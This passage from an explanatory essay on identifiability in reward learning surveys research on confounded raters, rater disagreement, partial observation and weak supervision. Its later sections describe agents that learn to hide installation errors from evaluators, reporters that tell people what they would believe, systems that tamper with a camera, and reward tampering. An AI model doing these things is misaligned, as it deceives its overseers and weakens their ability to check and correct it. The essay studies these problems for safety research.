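| Pairs where one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

Pairs with conflicting scores are harder to predict even without correlation, so the relevant drop is the one from 64.5% to 57.8%. Only conflicting pairs show how people weigh one feature against the other. If the score differences are normally distributed, half of all pairs conflict at a correlation of 0, but only 14% do at 0.9. The weights remain identifiable, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, but estimating them takes much more data. In the full dataset, the correlation was 0.63.

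### When the same person asks and judges

In many preference datasets, people type their own prompts and then choose between the answers, so the rater's aims affect both the prompt and the choice. This adds an arrow from H to X, which was missing from the labelling graph, and opens the path X ← H → S.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like detailed answers full of jargon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of experts and 30% of other people prefer the detailed answer, whatever the question. Experts write 80% of the niche questions and 10% of the everyday ones. The detailed answer then wins 70% of the time on niche questions and 35% of the time on everyday ones. A reward model trained on these choices will score the detailed answer higher on niche questions, although the topic affects nobody's preference. If experts are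 half of the raters and developers assign the prompts at random, the detailed answer wins 55% of the time on both kinds of question.

Whether this matters depends on who will use the model. If the same mix of people keeps asking the same questions, 70% of those who ask niche questions really will prefer the jargon. The error appears when patients start asking questions that only doctors used to ask.

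To measure the damage from confounding, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters judged helpfulness on one type of prompt and others judged harmlessness on another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had added synthetic labels for each type of prompt based on the other criterion. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's criterion, from 50% (no confounding) to 100%.

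All three reward models in the comparison received the rater's aim as an input. The first added the aim to the text. The second computed one shared set of features and had a separate output for each aim. The third also trained an opposing network to predict the aim from the shared features, and adjusted the features to make that prediction harder. The table gives percentage accuracy on prompts that did not match the rater's aim.

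| Training prompts that matched the aim | Aim added to the text | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and opposing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 70% | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

The more elaborate designs helped as long as some prompts did not match. When all prompts matched, there was no overlap, so the data lacked comparisons that no design can supply, and the elaborate designs did slightly worse than the simple one. In practice, developers rarely know a rater's aim, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring their aims from other information. They regard random assignment of prompts and answers as the gold standard.

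### Removing the influence of length and style

Other causal methods try to separate what raters value from features that merely accompany it, such as length or flattery. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, October 2025) proves two identification theorems for this problem.

The first requires a proxy for the unwanted feature, such as a word count. It assumes that hidden variables generate the text through an invertible process, and that the variables related to the proxy change enough when it changes. The text and the proxy then identify all the information independent of the proxy, up to a change in how it is encoded. If the proxy is word count, a reward model trained on this information cannot use length.

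The theorem does not use anyone's choices, so it cannot show what people value. It treats everything related to length as unwanted. Complete answers tend to be longer, so if completeness is one of the hidden variables, the method will discard it along with the padding.

The second theorem requires several raters but no proxy. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, with enough variety in the weights. Every genuine feature must influence all the raters, and no unwanted feature may do so. The genuine features are then those that influence every rater. Flattery therefore counts as genuine if every rater likes it, much as a misconception shared by all the doctors was mistaken for the truth. Anything that only some raters value is excluded.

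Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a proxy. In one test, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers in training, then weakened or reversed this link in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model was right 63% of the time, an ordinary one 47% and an earlier method 54%. In a second test, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour in training and negative ones mentioned size. In the worst case, their model was right 60% of the time, the ordinary one 31% and the earlier method 34%. The researchers knew which feature to remove in both tests because they had planted it.

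In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid naming the feature in advance. Their method splits a language model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the first part only. An opposing network is trained to predict the raters' choices from the second part, and training removes from that part the information that improves those predictions. A further training term keeps the two parts from losing information between them.

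An unwanted feature can also predict choices. If raters in the training data usually pick the longer answer, length helps the opposing network predict their choices, so training pushes length out of the second part and into the first, which determines the reward. The objective separates features that predict choices from features that do not, but this does not separate causes from features that merely accompany them. A penalty on the amount of information in the first part may remove some weak cues, but nothing in the objective distinguishes the unwanted cues from the rest.

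The method nevertheless performed well in tests. Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training, and before 30% of both in testing. Compared with training on clean data, this lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue by 11.4 percentage points, and theirs by 1.7 points. Without any planted phrase, their model was right on 72.3% of familiar pairs and 62.3% of pairs from unfamiliar dialogue datasets, against 70.6% and 59.7% for the ordinary model. These results are a reason to use the method, but they don't establish that the first part contains only what people value.

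### Values and decision rules

Three different explanations predict that a rater will always pick the longer answer. The rater may value length, may value brevity but always pick the answer they like less, or may value neither and pick the longer answer out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour does not determine their values. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains the person's values, and a planner p, the rule that turns values into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner fits, because p can ignore R and produce the observed behaviour anyway. In the labelling graph, p corresponds to the equation for S, and changing that equation together with the target gives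 observationally equivalent models of the kind behind Rodriguez Dominguez's theorem.

One might hope to dismiss the odd explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue as follows:

1. Every explanation contains a description of the behaviour, which we get by applying p to R.
2. A few more instructions turn a description of the behaviour into the "habit" explanation, in which R is zero everywhere.
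3. The habit explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation there is.

Reversing both the values and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the explanation in which people want the opposite of what they seem to want is about as simple as the sensible one. This holds for any programming language that can express these steps briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the explanation people would accept is much longer than the shortest one, because it has to include exactly how people go wrong. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine.

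Selecting the sensible explanation therefore requires an assumption that behaviour cannot confirm, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The Bradley–Terry formula contains one, that people tend to pick what they value more. Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that a program could adopt too.

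Developers can also measure part of the planner on tasks where they know the values. For example, if raters choose between solutions to a mathematics problem, and the aim is correctness, developers can use the answer key to measure how much a solution's length misleads the raters. Using that measurement to correct preferences between essays assumes that length misleads raters about essays to the same degree.

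### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Some kinds of feedback reveal less than others, even when the decision rule is known. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out what would remain unknown with unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They study an agent that earns rewards step by step, such as a robot crossing a room.

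| Feedback | What it leaves open about the rewards |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations with random errors of a known form | Moving reward between earlier and later steps, or between the possible results of an action |
| Bradley–Terry choices between any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
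| Bradley–Terry choices between complete runs | Some moving of reward between steps, and the rewards for unreachable steps |
| Error-free choices between any two stretches | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order and the zero point |
| Error-free choices between gambles over complete runs | The same as for Bradley–Terry choices between complete runs, and also the scale |

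The third row is consistent with the result that choices identify only differences. Here people can also compare a stretch of behaviour with an empty one, whose value is zero by definition, and this fixes the constant.

A rater's errors can reveal how much better one answer is than another. A rater who never makes a mistake picks the better answer every time, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10, so the choices show only which answer is better. A Bradley–Terry rater makes more mistakes when the answers are close, so the error rate measures the gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, and many other kinds of error carry no information about the gap.

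Error-free choices between pairs of answers reveal how a rater ranks the answers, but not how much more the rater values one than another. Whether that matters depends on how the choices are used. Suppose a rater prefers answer A to B and B to C. The values could be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. A developer who can always provide A needs only the ranking, but one who must choose between providing B for certain and tossing a coin between A and C needs to know more about the values. The toss is worth 5 on average, which is less than B in the first case and more in the second. Asking the rater to choose between B and the toss would show which option is worth more.

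Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources narrows down the reward function more than either source alone, provided each rules out some reward functions that the other does not. Most of the sources they study leave similar ambiguities about the reward function within a single environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

### Raters who want different things

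The strength of preferences matters most when raters disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 10. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so B has the higher average value. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 70% of the choices, and the Bradley–Terry formula puts it ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If people instead make errors at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts, A still wins 51.2% of the choices.

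If people choose without error, a population in which the 30% prefer B by only 1 unit would produce the same data, but A would have the higher average value. The choices therefore don't identify which answer is better on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a realistic case in which a company trains a college admissions assistant on the choices of its customers, most of whom are well off. These well-off customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, which helps the majority a little but badly harms the students who need the money.

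"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater was using. It proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against all the others. This ranking can contradict the majority. If 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then A beats B with 60% of the votes. But A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so the reward model puts B first.

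The ranking matches average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution's shape is not too unusual. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because people differ far more in how much they value that information than in how much they value most other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

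One proposed remedy is to learn a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single number. On the Anthropic data, one version attributed 11% of the variation in value to hidden context when all raters judged helpfulness and 23% when all judged harmlessness. The figure rose to 47% when the two sets were mixed, so the method detected the mixture without information about the raters' criteria.

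It also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. Ranking answers by a pessimistic estimate of their value reduced that share to 13.4% in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Disagreement among raters is easier to detect than to measure. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, no method that minimises an average loss can reliably estimate how much their preferences vary. In the example with A and B, if the values of each answer are modelled as normally distributed, a small average difference with a small spread fits the 70% as well as a large difference with a large spread, and A ranks first in both cases.

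### Repeated choices, rater types and intensity

One response is to infer types of rater from their choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the distribution of preferences, and that people would have to rank three or more answers. However, the review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) reports that pairwise choices can identify the types, except in special cases, if there are exactly two types, each type follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and people compare every pair among at least five answers.

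Two types require at least five answers because there must be at least as many pairs as unknowns. With n answers, each type has n − 1 unknown differences in value, and the share of the first type is one more unknown. Four answers give 7 unknowns but only 6 pairs, while five give 9 unknowns and 10 pairs. More types require more answers, and three types need at least seven, which give 20 unknowns and 21 pairs. Even then, having enough pairs does not guarantee a unique solution. Much preference data has only two answers per prompt, and a single pair is too few even for two types.

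Asking the same person repeatedly gives more information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the same known level of noise. The number of repeats needed from each person then grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average value that the ranking must resolve. No method can do fundamentally better under this assumption.

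One of their methods rests on the series

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ_k [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k,  for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

where p is the probability that a particular person picks A. With d choices from each person, it estimates the sum of the first d terms without bias, and averaging over many people removes the remaining noise. In the example with A and B, one choice per person gives an average of +0.02, which favours A. Four choices give −0.004, which already has the right sign, and ten give −0.18.

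Estimating the true figure of −2.3 takes many more choices, because someone who prefers B by 10 picks A only about once in 22,000 choices. The theorem avoids such cases by assuming that all values lie between 0 and 1. It also requires a person's repeated choices to be independent, which is doubtful if people remember what they picked before. Existing data contain few repeats. An early dataset from LM Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

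The assumption of equal noise is the most important one, because it makes different people's values comparable. Someone who prefers B by 1 unit with a tenth of the noise chooses B as often as someone who prefers it by 10 units, so we cannot tell them apart even from repeated choices. If the 30% in the example prefer B by only 1 unit and have less noise, the average difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and A is better after all.

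Developers could instead ask how strongly people prefer an answer. *ResponseRank* learns from both the direction and the relative strength of preferences, which improves its estimates when data is limited. It still identifies values only up to a constant. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people rate each answer with a number, ordinary least-squares regression recovers the average rating. This equals the average value only if everyone uses the rating scale in the same way.

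It is also debatable whether developers should want the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also note that raters whose choices feed into a Borda count can gain by misreporting their preferences. Misreporting is even simpler with ratings, because someone who prefers B by 1 can report 10, and the ratings will be the same as if the true preference were 10.

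## Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A person comparing two answers can read both. But when an AI system carries out a long task, such as installing software or operating machinery, the evaluator may see only a log, a video or a final report, and can miss problems that these don't show.

To represent this, the labelling graph needs one more variable, the observation O, between the events and the judgement:

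X — Y*,  X → O,  Y* → O,  O → S,  H → S,  X → θ,  S → θ

The evaluator learns about the events only through O, so no arrow runs directly from X or Y* to S. If H is independent of the rest, the labelling channel becomes

P(S = s | X = x, Y* = y) = Σ_o P(O = o | X = x, Y* = y) · P(S = s | O = o).

Two outcomes that produce the same observations therefore receive the same labels, so the swapping argument behind Rodriguez Dominguez's theorem applies to them.

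In the earlier examples, the radiologist and the network looked at the same scan. Here the trained model may have more information than the evaluator. X could include every command a program ran, while the evaluator saw only the last page of the log. Even if X determines the target exactly, training can fail to recover it, because the labels don't show which function of X the target is.

### The diamond in the vault

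*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond by operating the locks and machinery of a vault. The owner can watch the vault through a camera but can't follow the system's more complicated sequences of actions. The system's predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence, and the system picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some videos look good because the diamond is safe, and others because someone has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera.

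To forecast the video correctly in those cases, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using the predictor's internal calculations. People supply the answers for training. Two very different reporters could result:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
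- The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions. It computes what a person would conclude from them and gives that answer.

Suppose people label 1,000 scenes by the camera view.

| Scene | Number | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, normal view | 900 | safe | safe | safe |
| Diamond gone, empty view | 50 | missing | missing | missing |
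| Diamond gone, normal view | 50 | safe | missing | safe |

The direct translator is right about every scene, but its answers differ from 5% of the labels. The human simulator matches every label, so training favours it however many such scenes there are.

If the developers leave out the 50 misleading scenes, both reporters match all 950 remaining labels. Nobody can identify those scenes from the camera view, but the developers could avoid them by using only scenes in which a weak AI system operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. Christiano and colleagues point out that the two reporters then have the same loss, and that it isn't clear which one training would find. That depends on something other than the labels, such as which function the network learns more easily. The reporters would give different answers only later, when a stronger system tampered with the camera in ways that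 people couldn't detect.

The tie is also fragile. If two misleading scenes slip into the training data, the human simulator again fits better, by two labels.

### Good predictions and wrong hidden variables

Developers could try to avoid this by building a hidden variable called "diamond present" into the model, between the scene and the label. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt (2018) explains why such a variable may not end up with its intended meaning, even if the model predicts the labels well.

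One of his examples is a model of which drinks people buy, in which the hidden variable is how much a person values each drink. People prefer cold drinks on hot days, but the data don't include the temperature. Suppose the shop also raises prices on hot days. The model can then predict sales well by treating cold drinks as more attractive when they cost more, but it will be wrong about what happens if the shop raises prices in winter. The model might also estimate more similar values for the drinks and attribute more of the choices to chance.

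Unlike overfitting, this can happen with any amount of data. If we fit a straight line to points on a curve, the best line depends on which part of the curve the points come from, no matter how many points we have. Steinhardt notes that when a model can reproduce the true distribution, maximising its predictive accuracy recovers the correct parameters under certain technical conditions. Identifiability has to be one of them, because the different error rates that fit the fact-checkers' 38% all give the same predictive accuracy.

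As a partial remedy, Steinhardt proposes requiring good predictions in many situations, including ones that result from interventions. Any aspect of the hidden variable that we could measure in one of these situations would then have to match reality. For example, if "diamond present" really means "diamond visible on camera", the model will sometimes be wrong about what people find when they open the vault.

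### Recovering values from partial observations

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a related problem in which the target is how much people value what happened. An AI agent installs software, and an evaluator compares its work by reading logs. The learning algorithm has a full record of events, but the evaluator has only a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of events s behind each log o. The evaluator values the log at

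Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s),

where G(s), the return, is the value of the events themselves. Choices between logs follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to these averages. Ordinary training ignores the difference between events and logs, so it learns how good the events look.

In one example, the agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install another package, CUDA. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. Suppose attempts succeed half the time. If only the drivers appear in the log, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure.

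| Plan | True average value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Ordinary training therefore selects for hiding errors, unless an evaluator who sees such a log thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 83%.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to make its work look better, for example by printing long logs that the evaluator doesn't want. They assume that the events fully determine what the evaluator sees. If ordinary training then selects a policy that isn't truly best, that policy must have at least one of these faults compared with any truly best policy that training would reject.

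Knowing the evaluator's beliefs can help. When people see everything, their Bradley–Terry choices between complete runs determine the return up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that the same holds under partial observation if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

Here ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whichever log the evaluator sees. The set im Γ contains the returns that are sums of per-step rewards. A change in both sets doesn't affect any choice, so we can't detect it from the choices.

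The CUDA example remains ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks both settings are equally likely, the evaluator's choices determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 10. Both could be worth 10, or success could be worth 30 with errors hidden and −10 with errors logged. An agent trained on the second pair of values would hide errors. In an experiment with the numbers in the table, training that correctly accounted for the evaluator's beliefs still produced an agent that hid them.

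A similar example has no ambiguity. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, which leaves no message if it succeeds. A log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent stopped. Other logs reveal the value of stopping:

1. Comparing an agent that does nothing with one that tries NumPy first and visibly fails shows that a failure costs 1.
2. Adding 1 to the value of installing Python and then visibly failing with NumPy gives the value of Python alone.
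3. If the evaluator values the ambiguous log at 2.5 more than Python alone, and thinks there is a 50% chance that NumPy is installed, then NumPy is worth 5.

In both NumPy experiments, accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy, while ordinary training did not.

The calculation depends on knowing the 50%, because a 25% chance of something worth 10 would also add 2.5. A small error in the assumed probability has a limited effect on the inferred value. Assuming 45%, for example, gives about 5.6 instead of 5. Lang and colleagues prove that this holds in general when no ambiguity remains.

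Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a person's belief as a list of features, each with a strength, because writing down beliefs about every possible sequence of events is unrealistic. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it.

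Suppose an evaluator scores a video 8 if it seems to show a one-minute grasp, and 6 if it seems to show a two-minute grasp. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, each minute counts −2 and a grasp counts 10. A video in which the hand only spent a minute in front of the ball is therefore worth −2, even if the evaluator mistook it for a grasp and gave it 8. More generally, we can recover the values if the features of every possible course of events are a combination of the features that the evaluator perceives in the observations. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of the evaluator can also be enough, provided it can represent the same values and feedback, and the feedback fits only one set of values under that model. They suggest building such models from large pretrained networks, but have not tested this.

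The method works only if someone knows which features each course of events really has. In the robot example, someone has to know that the hand didn't grasp the ball. We can then learn what people want from their mistaken feedback, but the vault's owner can't use the same method to find out whether the diamond is there.

### Showing the evaluator more

Suppose a second camera reveals 40 of the 50 thefts that the first camera missed. The direct translator's answers then differ from only 1% of the labels, but the answers of a model that simulates a person watching both cameras still match all of them. Christiano and colleagues also worry that a sufficiently capable system could find plans that fool a person watching all the cameras.

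Another idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers and label the resulting scenes. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws, the operator might exploit flaw 9 while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90. The operator's label would be correct, but a reporter that simulates the observer would get the scene wrong. However, a reporter could instead simulate an ideal person who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels but miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

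Christiano and colleagues argue that people might be unable to understand some attacks even if AI assistants taught them the physics, because explaining something in human terms could take much more computation than learning to predict it. These worst-case arguments show that a bad reporter could fit the labels, but not that training would produce one.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that compares pairs of worlds with identical camera views, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters that are sensitive to the difference. But sensitivity alone does not identify the truth, because a reporter that outputs "safe" exactly when the diamond is gone is just as sensitive as one that is always right.

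### Independent checks and weaker supervisors

Opening the vault provides an auxiliary signal that does not depend on the camera. Checking a random 100 of the 1,000 scenes this way would reveal about 5 of the 50 hidden thefts. If the developers corrected those 5 labels and trained on all 1,000 scenes, the human simulator would disagree with 5 labels and the direct translator with 45, so training would still favour the simulator. On the 100 checked scenes alone, the translator makes no errors and the simulator makes 5. The developers therefore need to use the checked labels separately or give them much more weight.

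A similar need for reliable labels arises when a strong model, the student, learns from a weaker supervisor. The student sometimes becomes more accurate than the supervisor, but without the true answers it can be hard to know whether it has. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out when this is possible for numerical targets and students whose predictions are a linear function of the training labels. One such student is a network in which only the last layer is trained, by least squares. If f is the target, g the supervisor's prediction and s the student's, the gain in mean squared error is

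E[(g − f)²] − E[(s − f)²] = E[g²] − E[s²] − 2E[f · (g − s)].

The first two terms on the right depend only on the predictions. The last term also depends on the target, but only through the average of its product with g − s, the part of the supervisor's labels that the student didn't learn.

That one unknown number can reverse the conclusion. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical inputs, supervisors and students, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. In one, the student's error is 4.25, higher than the supervisor's 3.25. In the other, the student's error is 8.25, lower than the supervisor's 11.25.

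The gains can sometimes be known if the supervisors learned from the true target by known rules, such as least squares on known features. Some parts of the target may then be invisible to all the supervisors. If the supervisors' predictions contain nothing from this blind spot, the gains are identifiable exactly when the students' predictions contain nothing from it either. Ranking the students requires only that their predictions all have the same component in the blind spot.

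Otherwise, developers need some correct labels. To choose between m supervisors, they need to estimate at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. These results don't cover the more common practice of training all the layers of a network, because the network's predictions are then not linear in the labels.

### Changing what a judge sees

Researchers can also intervene on O by changing what an evaluator sees and keeping everything else the same. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, do this with AI models that judge written reasoning about images. In their structural causal model, the image and the text determine the correct verdict. The judge's verdict depends on the image, the text and a noise term. Because the researchers edit the images themselves, they can measure how an edit affects the judge's verdict without assumptions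 about confounding.

Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 40 but the text says 60. The researchers redraw the bar at 60, which makes the text correct, and record whether the judge's verdict changes. The grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after such edits minus the share that change when the researchers only save the image in a different form. A low score could mean that the judge ignores the image, or that it uses the image but misses the edit.

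A second test can help distinguish these explanations. The judge scores a correct text and an incorrect one against the original chart, and the detection rate is how often it scores the correct text higher. Suppose a judge reads the original bar correctly 80% of the time and the edited bar 50% of the time, and resaving the image changes 4% of its verdicts. Its detection rate is 80% and its grounding score is 50 − 4 = 46%, a gap of 34 points. Resaving accounts for 4 of those points, and the other 30 are the drop in the judge's accuracy from the original bar to the edited one.

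Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this calculation identifies the drop in reading accuracy under three main assumptions:

- The image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of it matches the text.
- Apart from that match, the judge scores the correct and incorrect texts in the same way.
- A judge that misreads the original image never happens to read the false value in the text.

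The last assumption fails when there are only two possible values, as in one of their two main datasets.

They tested nine judges on four datasets. On the two main ones, every judge's grounding score was lower than its detection rate. Under the second assumption, a judge that ignores the image can have a detection rate of at most 50%. In six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the detection rate was above 50% but the grounding score was below 0.20, so relying on the score alone could have led an auditor to reject a judge that was using the image. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-Vision detected the error in all 22 science questions but had a grounding score of zero. This may be partly because of how the researchers converted scores into verdicts, since they found that scores on this dataset could change without changing the verdict.

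The edits identify how the image affects the verdict, but not whether the verdict is correct, so a judge that always gave the wrong verdict would also have a perfect grounding score.

In the vault, changing the picture on the owner's screen would show how labels depend on the view. But setting O removes the arrow from Y* to O, so this experiment can't show whether the camera reflects what is in the room. Testing that requires intervening on the diamond. Suppose staff secretly remove it 100 times and the camera shows an empty pedestal 90 times. If people mark 95% of empty views and 2% of normal views "missing", they catch 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 86%, of the staged thefts. The 14% they miss is one of the two error rates needed to correct the labels. Using it assumes that real thefts affect the camera in the same way as staged ones, which is doubtful if a capable system is choosing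 plans by how they look.

### When the model affects its evaluator

In the labelling graph, no arrows lead out of the trained parameters θ. Once the model starts acting, its actions A can change what the evaluator sees, and perhaps also the evaluator's beliefs or tastes:

θ → A → O → S,  A → H → S.

The new labels may then train the next version of the model.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such effects with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs where some variables are decisions and others are utilities, the quantities that the system is trained to maximise. In one example, a program recommends posts to a user and is trained to get clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, but can also affect later clicks by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the program to use only the direct path. To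 isolate the path through opinions, the relevant quantity is how often the user would click on the usual posts if the user held the opinions that different posts would have produced.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the diagrams to systems that could interfere with their own rewards or with the feedback that trains them. Influencing a variable can be a means to a higher reward only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to the reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper with a variable, but it can't prove that one exists. In the vault, a path runs from the actions through the camera to the label, so we can't rule out an incentive to tamper with the camera.

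These arrows also make error rates less stable. If people miss 14% of thefts before training, their labels give those thefts the same reward as keeping the diamond safe. Training on the labels can then make undetected thefts more common, so people may miss more than 14% of thefts by the next version of the model.
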